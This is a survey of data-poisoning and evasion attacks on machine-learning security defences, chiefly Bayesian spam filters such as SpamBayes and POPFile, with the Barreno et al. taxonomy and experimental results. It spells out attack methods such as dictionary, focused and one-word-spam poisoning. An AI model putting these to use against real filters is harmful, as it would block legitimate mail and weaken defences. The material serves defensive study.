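# Poisoning of machine-learning cyberdefences: spam filters, malware classifiers, worm signatures and DDoS detection

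## How learned filters are trained and how attackers reach the training data

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. In computer security, the target is often a defence, such as a spam filter, a classifier that recognises malicious software (malware), or a detector that finds hostile traffic entering a network. These defences learn from real mail, files and traffic, and attackers produce some of each. An attacker can therefore send material designed to change what the defence learns. After the next round of training, the defence may miss attacks or block legitimate mail, files or traffic.

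Much of the research on hostile traffic concerns worms and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own by exploiting flaws in their software. A DDoS attack floods a server or network with traffic from many machines at once, until legitimate users can't reach it.

### What a learned filter is, and why it goes stale

A filter sorts items into two classes, malicious and legitimate. At first, people wrote the sorting rules by hand. Network filters relied on signatures, which are byte patterns that identify a known attack. According to *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005), security experts studied recorded traffic and wrote a signature, typically hours or days after the worm's release. Hand-written rules also tend to fail against attacks that nobody has seen before. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson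 and colleagues, 2006) gives that failure as the reason researchers brought machine learning into intrusion detection, which is the spotting of break-ins from network activity.

A learned filter gets its rules from a training set, a collection of items that each carry a label, "malicious" or "legitimate". The training algorithm searches a family of possible rules for the one that makes the fewest errors on the training set. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual form of this search as

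f* = the rule f that minimises Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here x is an item, y its label and f(x) the rule's verdict. The term ℓ penalises each disagreement between verdict and label, summed over the whole training set. The last term, ρ, grows with the complexity of the rule, and the weight λ sets how much that complexity counts against it. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote x or who chose y. In a simple spam filter, the learned rule is little more than a list of scores for tokens (words or strings of characters). A token scores high if it is common in the training spam and low if it is common in ham, or legitimate mail.

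A learned filter works only if future items resemble its training set, an assumption that statisticians call stationarity. Spam constantly violates this assumption. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, points out that words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak evidence of spam until a money-transfer scam made them strong evidence. In April 2003 there was a surge of spam advertising playing cards of "Iraq's Most Wanted", and after it subsided, few of the words peculiar to it kept any predictive value. The share of mail that is spam also changes from day to day, and ranged from 32 to 90 per cent in one month of one user's mail.

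Some of this drift reflects changing fashions, and some is a response to the filters. Once filters began scanning for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra". When data drifts, models built on older data become less accurate, according to the review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016). Virus authors also routinely re-encode their programs so that successive copies consist of different bytes, as Newsome and colleagues note. Legitimate activity drifts too, even without an adversary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions detectors in industrial plants that operators often retrain because the plant's normal signals shift over time.

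### The retraining loop

So the operator of a learned filter has to keep retraining it. Each cycle has five steps, and outsiders can reach some much more easily than others.

1. The operator collects recent mail, files or traffic. An outsider gets in here by ordinary means: sending a message to a protected address, submitting a file to a collection that defenders share, or generating traffic towards a monitored network.
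2. Someone or something labels what came in. If a mail provider uses its customers' "report spam" clicks as labels, anyone with an account can supply some. If staff label by hand, the outsider has to hope that they misjudge.
3. The algorithm trains a new model. Outsiders rarely touch this step directly, and NIST treats tampering with the model's parameters or the program code as separate capabilities from control over data.
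4. The operator deploys the model, which now judges live items. An attacker can send things and, if there is any feedback, see which ones get through.
5. Those live items go back into the pool, and collection starts again.

The last step makes the arrangement vulnerable because whatever an attacker sends to today's filter may become training material for the next one. Some systems train continuously on incoming data, which researchers call online learning. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006 that because such a system is designed to change its predictions, an adversary keeps having chances to influence how they change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect.

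How much an attacker can do depends heavily on the labels. The four defences differ more in their labels than in who supplies the data.

| Defence | Who supplies the data | Who supplies the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Anyone who can send mail to a protected address | Recipients who report or refile messages, or staff who sort them by hand |
| Malware classifier | Defenders and malware authors alike, through shared collections of files | Mostly antivirus programs |
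| Worm-signature generator | Any machine whose traffic reaches the monitored network | An automatic classifier that marks traffic as suspicious from its behaviour |
| DDoS detector | Every sender of traffic to the protected network, attacking machines included | Often nobody: the detector takes recent traffic as normal, or keeps only what it has already passed |

An attacker targeting a malware classifier may be able to supply training files but not choose their labels. NIST describes attackers who submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, whose shared collections defenders use for training, while antivirus signatures or other external methods determine the labels. Such an attacker can try clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct but the file contents are designed to mislead the classifier.

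A spammer faces a similar limit, since recipients will usually mark a stranger's attack messages as spam. This doesn't hinder an attacker who wants the filter to treat certain words as evidence of spam, but it seriously hampers one who wants those words treated as evidence of legitimate mail.

Worm-signature generators make the attacker's task easier. Autograph, for example, looks for machines that scan, meaning that they contact many addresses in search of vulnerable ones. It treats those machines as infected and derives its blocking rules from what they send. An attacker can therefore get traffic labelled malicious by scanning first and then sending that traffic from the same machine.

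Traffic detectors that learn what is normal may use their own past verdicts as labels. Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that retrains only on items it has already classed as normal. This rule keeps blatant intrusions out of the training data, but items just inside the boundary can still get in.

### Poisoning and evasion

An example that Barreno and colleagues made up for their 2010 paper shows how poisoning differs from evasion, which is more familiar. A spammer wants to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!"

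In the poisoning version, the spammer first sends a different message: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" It reads as friendly advice but contains exactly the same words as the pitch (only "you" occurs twice), so a filter that records only which words are present, not their order, cannot tell the two apart. If the advice enters the training set as ham, the next model treats that combination of words as a mark of legitimate mail. The spammer then sends the pitch undisguised, and it passes the filter.

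In an evasion attack, the spammer alters the message and leaves the training data alone, perhaps by writing "w.at.ch" or choosing a rarer synonym. The altered message may get past the filter, but the model has not changed and would still send the original message to the spam folder.

A spammer who poisons a filter must wait for the operator to retrain it on the misleading messages before starting the real campaign. Poisoning also works poorly for words such as "Viagra" that are already overwhelming evidence of spam. Evasion works at once, but garbled advertisements sell less, and it is much more effective when the spammer can learn which messages got through. According to Barreno and colleagues, the known attacks by spammers on deployed filters as of 2010 tended to be evasion, and these differences probably explain part of that pattern. They considered poisoning the more interesting danger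 because it is unique to systems that learn and potentially more harmful.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can go wrong in two directions. A false negative is a malicious item that the filter treats as legitimate: spam in the inbox, or a worm inside the network. A false positive is a legitimate item that the filter treats as malicious. (Some filters hedge. SpamBayes, a widely studied spam filter, also has an "unsure" verdict.)

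For mail, Fawcett judges a false positive to be usually far worse than a miss. A missed spam message is slightly irritating, but a blocked legitimate message may be important, and if the server deletes it outright, neither sender nor recipient may ever find out. Fawcett cites the chief technology officer of BrightMail, a mail-filtering company, who argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users then have to go through the spam folder by hand.

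There is no agreed figure for how much worse a false positive is than a missed spam. Fawcett assumes a ratio of ten to one for the sake of a calculation, which would make 5 blocked legitimate emails as bad as 50 missed spams. Other researchers he surveys used ratios from 1 to 100. The right ratio depends on the user and on what happens to blocked mail. A false positive that goes to a folder for later checking is much more tolerable than one the server deletes. In other defences, false positives are not necessarily worse than misses. One missed worm can compromise a machine, and it is not obvious that this is less harmful than blocking some web requests. False positives are a particular problem for DDoS filters, because keeping legitimate visitors out is the attacker's aim.

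The asymmetry gives attackers a reason to aim for false positives. Barreno and colleagues reason that if a filter blocks enough legitimate mail, the user will probably switch it off and then see all the spam. They also imagine a business owner who gets a competitor's incoming orders classed as spam.

### The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues

The Berkeley group combined these distinctions in a scheme it proposed in 2006 and refined in 2010. The scheme classifies an attack on a learning system by three independent questions, each with two possible answers, which gives eight classes.

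Attacks that influence the training data are causative, and correspond to poisoning. All others are exploratory, which includes evasion and probing a filter to find out what it lets through.

An integrity attack aims to cause false negatives, so that malicious items get in, while an availability attack aims to make the defence unusable, usually by causing false positives. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues described an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively useless, but the 2010 definition ties the term mainly to false positives.

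One axis is how specific the attacker's goal is. A targeted attack concerns one item or a few, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class. The paper stresses that each axis is a spectrum, especially this one.

In the watch example, the friendly message that teaches a filter to accept one planned advertisement is a causative, targeted integrity attack. If the spammer has many variants and doesn't mind which get through, the attack is indiscriminate. Disguising the word "watch" is an exploratory integrity attack. The business owner who poisons a filter against a competitor's orders is mounting a causative, targeted availability attack, while a spammer who poisons it to get the whole filter switched off is mounting an indiscriminate one. There are few examples of exploratory availability attacks. The 2010 paper describes a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender of a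 huge mailing, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's inbox. It suggests that an attacker who wants to deny service but can't influence the training data probably has easier ways to do it.

Current official terminology differs slightly. NIST uses "poisoning" for attacks at training time and "evasion" for disguising items at deployment. It keeps the terms "availability" and "integrity", but describes availability poisoning as typically a general degradation of the model and classifies targeted poisoning under integrity. It also classifies backdoors under integrity. These are rules that an attacker plants in a model during training so that a chosen pattern later triggers a wrong verdict. Under NIST's scheme, the business owner's attack would count as an integrity violation, although its whole effect is to block legitimate mail. The Berkeley scheme separates such attacks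 from integrity violations.

NIST notes that availability poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures because the degradation is large. An attack that gets one particular item accepted may barely change those figures, so a defender who relies on them could miss it.

The taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues also models each attack as a game in which the defender first commits to a training algorithm. In the exploratory game, the attacker has no influence on the training data and affects only the items that the trained model classifies. In the causative game, the attacker influences the training data first and the items to be classified afterwards. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and often something about the training set, and they say they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one.

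Michael Kearns and Ming Li published a theoretical result in 1993, cited by both Berkeley papers, on how large a share of the training data such an attacker would need. If the defender wants an error rate no higher than ε, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent the learner from achieving it once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a filter that may err on one message in a hundred, that is one training example in 101.

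This small figure describes a worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the corrupted examples, including their labels. It also comes from one mathematical model of learning that does not cover every real system. Spammers as a group write far more than one message in 101, yet filters learn from their messages quite well because most spam looks like spam and is labelled correctly. The harm comes from examples built to mislead, and the number needed depends on the filter and on who labels its data.

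## Word attacks on Bayesian spam filters, 2004–2006

Most of the learned spam filters that spread after 2002 were naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes filter estimates, for each token, how strongly it points to spam, then combines the estimates as if each token were an independent piece of evidence. Paul Graham, the programmer whose essay *A plan for spam* popularised the method, described a simple version. As Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, explains it, if "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and in 3 of 500 legitimate emails, its spam probability is

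(200/1000) / (200/1000 + 3/500) = 0.971

For each new message, the filter picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction. It then computes

p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

and Graham's filter treated a message as spam if the result exceeded 0.9.

Innocent and incriminating tokens count equally in this formula. If all fifteen tokens score either 0.97 or 0.03, eight at 0.03 outweigh seven at 0.97, and the message passes. A spammer could therefore leave the sales pitch unchanged and pad the message with innocent words.

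By August 2003, spammers were padding messages with random dictionary words or long passages from books and news-agency articles, according to Graham (2003) in *So Far, So Good*. That November, SpamBayes users discussed a spam message that combined random words, nearly white text and a remote image. Links and headers usually gave such messages away, but apparently not this one, according to Malayter (2003) in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*.

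Graham had already answered this idea in 2002. A neutral word such as "onion" never gets into the top fifteen, however many neutral words the spammer adds. Only especially innocent words can outweigh "viagra", and those are the names of the recipient's friends and family and the words used in the recipient's work. They differ for each recipient, and Graham thought spammers had no way to find them. A year later he reported that his own filter still caught over 99.7 per cent of spam.

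Graham's argument assumes that each user has a filter trained on their own mail. But in the same essay he urged AOL and Microsoft to start their customers off with filters built from everybody's mail, because many people would never train one themselves. A filter shared by millions of people uses the same list of innocent words for all of them.

Companies disagreed about whether padding worked, and their views matched the kind of filter they sold. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, claimed it did. Process Software and Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, said it had little or no effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, as the author of the Bayesian filter POPFile, though he spent much of his effort attacking it. All sides called the practice "Bayesian poisoning", but most of the experiments tested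 evasion.

### Random words and remote images

Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on the spam filter POPFile at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. In one, he added random words to a short spam message without knowing which versions got through. By his later account, the filter delivered only 0.04 per cent of these versions.

The other attack used feedback. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. The sender can then see that the message arrived and was opened. Graham-Cumming fed the random words from each message, along with whether its image had been fetched, into a second Bayesian filter on the attacker's side. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this filter had identified a small set of words that could get a spam past the user's filter.

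This is evasion, since only the attacker's own filter learned from the exercise. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) pointed out in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* that spammers' lists ran to millions of addresses, so attacking every user this way would take trillions of messages. The defence was simple, because the mail program only had to stop fetching remote images. Atwood reported in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that Microsoft made this the default in Outlook Express, for senders outside the user's address book, with Windows XP Service Pack 2.

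There were easier ways to learn a person's innocent words. In the online discussion *spam classification breaker* that February, Graham-Cumming (2004) said he had collected uncommon words that appeared online around his email address. About 40 per cent of them were "pure ham" to his filter. The method was less effective than feedback, but it required no test messages, and it weakens Graham's claim that spammers can't discover such words. Another participant had seen spam sent as a reply to the victim's post on a public mailing list, with the original text included. He had seen this very rarely, and thought it was still much more expensive than sending one email to millions of addresses.

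### Common words against SpamBayes and CRM114

A less personal approach is to guess words that are innocent for nearly everyone. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested this in 2004 on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They trained the filters on public collections of 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages, then padded one short spam that both filters recognised easily. They added 10 to 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. Some versions used dictionary words, and others used words from a list of common English words after they had removed the spammy ones.

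CRM114 caught every version, but SpamBayes did much worse. With 50 common words added to each message, it classed 984 of the 1,000 messages as "unsure" and none as ham. With 100 words it classed 943 as ham, and with 200 it classed all of them as ham. Dictionary words were about a quarter as effective as common words.

Wittel and Wu suspected that the common words had created sequences that CRM114 scored as spam. CRM114 scores patterns of several words, and words picked at random are unlikely to form phrases that occur in real correspondence. But the comparison with SpamBayes was uneven, because CRM114 was trained only on messages it had misclassified, as its documentation recommended, while SpamBayes was trained on the whole collection.

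Users of SpamBayes objected to the test on the developers' mailing list. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, complained that the test message had only a sender and a subject line, whereas real mail has far more header information, much of it useful to a filter. In the same thread, Pitt (2004) noted that the message also lacked records of the servers that had relayed it. He also suspected that 3,000 public messages contain many more common words than one person's mail does. Epler (2004) checked a list of common English words against his own filter's database and found that some were strong signs of spam and few were more than weak signs of legitimate mail.

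Meyer then reran the experiment. With public training mail the attack worked again, and adding 100 common words got 781 of 1,000 messages classed as ham. When he trained SpamBayes on his own mail instead and kept the same bare message, none of the padded versions was classed as ham, at any length or under any of the three training schemes he tried. Under one scheme, though, adding 300 words still moved 903 of the 1,000 messages from "spam" to "unsure". This is a single user's mailbox, but the result supports Graham's point about personal filters and suggests that the public training mail mattered more to the original result than the missing headers did.

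### Padding that damages the filter

All these padded messages were meant to get past the filter. Stern and colleagues asked a question about poisoning: what happens to a filter that learns from such messages? When a user correctly marks one as spam, the filter treats every ordinary word in the padding as slightly more suspicious. Enough of this padding should make the filter block legitimate mail.

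Let s be the share of spam that contains a given word, h the share of legitimate mail that contains it, and q the share of all mail that is spam. The filter estimates the word's spam probability as

s·q / (s·q + h·(1 − q))

Padding raises s and leaves h unchanged, so the probability can only rise. If the two classes have equal weight, a word that occurs in 2 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of legitimate mail has a spam probability of 0.17. If spammers then pad every message with 100 random draws from a list of 1,000 words that includes it, the word appears in about 11 per cent of spam and its probability rises to 0.53. A word that was good evidence of legitimate mail is then of almost no use in telling the two classes apart. The same happens to the other words on the list.

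Stern and colleagues used a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. They added 100 words to the body of every spam and two to its subject line, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common words in English, which made up 43 per cent of all the text in the collection. Precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fell from 84.7 to 67.1 per cent in a filter that used every word and from 94.5 to 84.5 per cent in one that kept only the most informative words. The published rates imply that the number of legitimate messages blocked rose from roughly 87 to about 235 with the first filter and from about 28 to about 88 with the second.

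The padding did not help the spam get past the two filters, which both caught 99.6 per cent of it before and all of it afterwards. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, this is an indiscriminate availability attack, and the spammer gains only if annoyed users give up on filtering.

Stern and colleagues didn't consider this attack an immediate danger. They had padded every spam in the training set, which in practice would require all the most active spammers to cooperate. They compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, because any spammer who left out the padding would get more mail delivered than the others. Filters already trained on years of clean mail would also change slowly, although newly installed ones would lack this protection.

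A presentation by SpamAssassin (2004), the open-source filter project, nevertheless said this attack works, provided that the words resemble conversational English and users train their filters on the spam. Mason (2008), one of the attack's inventors, wrote in *interesting paper* that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He was commenting on a new, stronger version that adds whole dictionaries to spam.

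Stern and colleagues proposed two countermeasures. A filter can ignore the most common words, but then it may have to judge some messages by their headers alone. They preferred to weight each word by how hard it would be for a stranger to guess that the user uses it, which puts Graham's argument about personal vocabulary into practice. The filter would pull the scores of easily guessed words towards 0.5 and leave the scores of words such as the names of friends and hobbies unchanged.

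### Good words and retraining

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek returned to evasion with much more data, training two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail had labelled as spam or legitimate. Each filter was the same for every user, so an attacker needed only one list of innocent words. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up a weight for each word but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

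Each attack was measured by the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through the filter. Random dictionary words made messages look *more* like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words helped, but between 845 and 2,110 were needed. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the right source of ordinary English, 112 of these words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, without any feedback from the filter.

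An attacker with an account on the system can also send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with a message that the filter only just blocks, adds one word at a time, and notes which words get it through. Lowd and Meek tried a quick search, which stops after finding a set number of these good words, and a thorough one, which looks for the best.

| Attack | Added words, naive Bayes (test messages) | Added words, maximum entropy (test messages) |
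|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate in normal use but much easier to beat when the attacker had feedback, because it put very large weights on some words. Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

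Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added the correctly labelled set to the training data, and duplicated it to give it more weight. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63 to 87 per cent less spam under attack, and the maximum entropy filter let nearly all spam through. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much as they had before any attack.

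Graham-Cumming summarised this as retraining that works even when the retraining data is poisoned. That wording overstates the result, because the added mail was attack mail correctly labelled as spam, from which a filter can learn that the good words no longer indicate legitimate mail. The published results also cover only the spam that the filters blocked, so they don't show whether the filtering of legitimate mail got worse, which was the harm that Stern and colleagues had found. Lowd and Meek called the study preliminary and said they assumed, and hoped, that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

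### One-word spams

Graham-Cumming's 2006 article added an attack that works entirely by poisoning. It dilutes words that indicate spam so that the filter treats them as weaker evidence, rather than making innocent words look like signs of spam.

A Bayesian filter typically estimates how common a word is in spam by dividing the number of spams that contain it by the total number of spams. An attacker can't reduce the first number but can inflate the total. In Graham's example, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and scores 0.971. Suppose the filter learns from 100 junk messages for every real spam, none of them containing "cash". The word then occurs in 200 of 101,000 spams, or about 0.2 per cent, against 0.6 per cent of legitimate mail, and its score falls to 0.25. The estimated frequencies of all the other words typical of spam fall in the same proportion.

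Graham-Cumming's junk messages each had the header of a real spam and a body consisting of one random eight-letter string. Because of the header, the filter always recognised them as spam. It ran in train-on-everything mode, using its own classification of each message as the training label and learning from it immediately, so no user had to do anything. The labels were also correct, which makes this an early case of clean-label poisoning.

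He trained the filter on a public collection and tested it on 10,075 of his own emails, 3,417 of them spam. Without the attack, it caught 99.80 per cent of the spam and blocked 0.06 per cent of the legitimate mail. He then repeated the test with 10 one-word spams added for every original spam, then 20, and so on up to 100. At 100, or 341,700 extra messages, detection fell to under 97 per cent.

By his count, the attack got 101 of the 3,417 spams delivered. That fits "under 97" only if the 101 exclude the seven or so that the filter would have missed anyway. The attacker therefore sent about 3,400 junk messages for each additional spam delivered, and the filter blocked slightly less legitimate mail than before. The filter held up much better than the "cash" example would suggest, presumably because many spam words hardly ever occur in legitimate mail and remain strong evidence of spam even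 after heavy dilution.

The attack depends on self-training. A filter that learns only from its mistakes would never learn from the one-word spams, because it classifies them correctly. Graham-Cumming's other fix was to purge rarely seen words from the database. Purging is enough for filters that divide by the total number of words, but a filter that divides by the number of messages would also have to stop counting the messages that the purged words came from. Filters that count words are otherwise easier to attack, because the attacker can put many random words into each message and send fewer messages.

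His verdict was that Bayesian poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable". For the one-word attack the numbers bear him out.

### A word repeated a thousand times

Five months later, Graham-Cumming helped to show an attack on his own program that took much less effort. POPFile counted every occurrence of a word in a message. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, took a pharmacy spam that POPFile had caught and added the word "one" 1,000 times. In that user's database, "one" pointed only slightly towards ham, with a probability of 0.536 against 0.464 for spam. The ratio of those two numbers, raised to the 1,000th power, is about 10⁶², so POPFile classified the message as ham with near certainty.

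Up to this point the attack is evasion, and the spammer needs no knowledge of the recipient. In the filter databases of several long-time users, between 50 and 80 per cent of the most common English words counted as evidence of legitimate mail ("ham"). Guillion and Graham-Cumming inferred that a single common word would work about that often.

The attack becomes poisoning when the user corrects the filter's mistake. Moving the message to the spam folder adds 1,000 to the spam count of "one". To demonstrate this, the researchers sent three spams padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", let POPFile misjudge them, and reclassified them as spam. POPFile then blocked a short, friendly email thanking the recipient for a message and promising to look at it the following week. The researchers had chosen the words to hit that particular email, so the test shows that the damage is possible but does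 not measure how often it would occur. The spam score printed for the blocked email also matches the score for the unrelated pharmacy spam to six decimal places, which may be a copying error.

A user who conscientiously corrects the filter helps the attacker here, just as the self-training filter did with the one-word spams. Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggested simple fixes: ignoring a longer list of common words, disregarding words with probabilities close to 0.5, or limiting how often a word can count within one message. SpamBayes and DSPAM, another Bayesian filter, already counted each word only once per message.

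## The SpamBayes experiments: making a filter block legitimate mail

SpamBayes counts each word in a message only once, but it is still vulnerable to a message that contains thousands of different words, because it learns something about each of them. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley (2008) used such messages to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. They needed about one in every hundred training messages to be an attack message, whereas Stern and colleagues had padded every spam in the training set to get this effect.

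In their scenario, an organisation filters all its users' mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on everything that arrives. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the header. Every attack message enters the training set correctly labelled as spam, so these are clean-label attacks. In the Berkeley taxonomy, they are causative availability attacks.

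### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes first gives each token w a raw score between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam), which is Graham's spam probability written in terms of message counts:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the token w. If the training set has equal numbers of spam and ham messages, P(w) is the share of the messages containing w that are spam.

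A raw score based on one or two messages is unreliable, so the filter pulls it towards a default value x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token, and s is the weight of the default score x, measured in messages. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, for example, a token that has occurred in one spam and nowhere else scores 0.75 instead of 1.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes picks at most 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling the results of independent statistical tests:

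H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

Here n is the number of tokens used, and χ²₂ₙ(z) is the probability that a chi-square variable with 2n degrees of freedom is below z. If nearly all the tokens indicate spam, H is close to 1 and S is close to 0, so the message score I is close to 1. If nearly all indicate ham, I is close to 0. If there is strong evidence for both, H and S are both small, so I is close to 0.5.

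By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if its score I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, while others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure verdict on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a false positive, because a filter that is unsure about everything saves its user no time.

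### Why rare words change sides

If a filter trains on 5,000 spams, 5,000 legitimate messages and 101 attack messages that it learns as spam, the effect on a word in the attack messages depends on how common the word was in the other 10,000.

| Messages containing the word before the attack | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 spam, 10 ham | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 20 spam, 200 ham | 0.09 | 0.37 |
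| 100 spam, 1,000 ham | 0.09 | 0.16 |

All three words were ten times as common in ham as in spam, so they started with the same score. But the first word's score was based on only 11 messages, so 101 new ones change it a lot. The third word's score was based on 1,100 messages and hardly changes.

A word counts as evidence of spam once it occurs in a larger share of the spam than of the legitimate mail. The attack messages make up about 2 per cent of the enlarged spam collection, so they turn almost any word that occurs in less than 2 per cent of the legitimate mail into evidence of spam, even if no real spam has ever contained it. Most words are rare in ordinary text, so this affects most of the words in a dictionary. Stern and colleagues used only the 1,000 most common English words, which explains why they needed so much more padding.

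The score of a word that the filter has never seen moves even further, from a neutral 0.5 to 0.995 with x = 0.5 and s = 1. The attack barely affects words that the attacker leaves out. If the attacker left out the word in the first row, dilution would lower its score only from 0.091 to 0.089.

The attack can get a legitimate message blocked by raising the scores of only some of its words. Suppose a message has ten significant tokens, each scoring 0.09, so the message scores almost zero. If the attack raises four of them to 0.91, the message score rises to about 0.32 and the verdict becomes "unsure". If it raises eight, the score is about 0.97 and the filter blocks the message.

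### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail except its language can send a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues argue that extra tokens never weaken the attack, because adding a token to an attack message doesn't change the scores of the others, and raising a token's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The ideal attack message would therefore contain every possible token. Nobody can write such a message, but the researchers simulated its effect and compared it with attacks that used two real word lists. One was the 98,568-word dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. The other was the 90,000 most common words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

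The mail came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 39,399 legitimate messages and 52,790 spams, built around the email of the energy company Enron. The researchers drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and repeatedly trained SpamBayes on nine-tenths of them and tested it on the rest. When attack messages made up 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of the legitimate mail. The ideal attack caused a much higher share to be misclassified, and the Aspell dictionary a lower one. The Usenet list was shorter than the dictionary but included slang and common misspellings found in real correspondence. Nelson and colleagues concluded that most users would gain nothing from running the filter after any of these attacks.

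Many of the affected messages ended up as "unsure". The Berkeley group published a rerun in 2010, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and the same 1 per cent of attack mail. The Usenet list made the filter class 24 per cent of legitimate messages as spam and another 29 per cent as unsure. For the Aspell dictionary, the figures were 12 and 23 per cent. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) reports that neither the size of the training set nor its share of spam made much difference to the attacks.

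The 1 per cent is a share of messages, and each attack message is about 300 times as long as an average message in the collection. Nelson and colleagues point out that when Usenet attack messages made up 2 per cent of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. Messages built from the Aspell dictionary contained 7 times as many. At 1 per cent, the Usenet attack would contain about three times as many tokens as the original mail, so the attacker would have written roughly three-quarters of the text in the training set.

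The researchers thought the number of messages was more visible than the number of tokens. This is debatable, because a plain-text email of 90,000 different words probably takes up more than half a megabyte, and a mail server can measure a message's size without reading it.

On the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from any one message. A limit of 300, roughly the average message length in this collection, would force the attacker to send far more messages. Getting each of the 90,000 words into 101 spams would take at least 30,300 messages, three times the size of the original training set. The attacker could send fewer by using a shorter word list, but that would leave out words that the victim's correspondents may use.

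### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a client from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the client junk mail containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it may block the bid. The filter still works normally for other mail, so the client has no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

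The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and trained SpamBayes on 5,000 other messages, half of them spam, plus 300 attack messages. They simulated incomplete knowledge by giving the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word of the target correctly. When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the words, the verdict changed for 60 per cent of the targets. An attacker who guessed 90 per cent of the words kept the target out of the inbox about 90 per cent of the time. Partial knowledge is often enough because a correct guess raises a word's spam score sharply, while the scores of the words the attacker misses fall only slightly.

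With only 20 targets, the 12 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 36 and 81 per cent. The paper also wrongly describes the 300 attack messages as 16 per cent of the original training set of 5,000. They were 6 per cent, so the attack needed a smaller share than the paper states. Barreno repeats the 16 per cent in his thesis for an inbox of 10,000 messages, of which 300 would be 3 per cent.

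The results in the thesis are also much stronger, although it appeared only a month after the paper. In the paper, 100 attack messages containing about half the target's words changed the verdict on 32 per cent of the targets in a 5,000-message inbox. In the thesis, the same number of messages against an inbox of the same size worked nearly every time. Barreno doesn't explain the difference, but the attack messages' headers may have caused it. The researchers copied them from real spam, and for the thesis Barreno made sure that the lines describing a message's format matched its new body. If they didn't match in the earlier test, SpamBayes may have failed to read some of the attack words.

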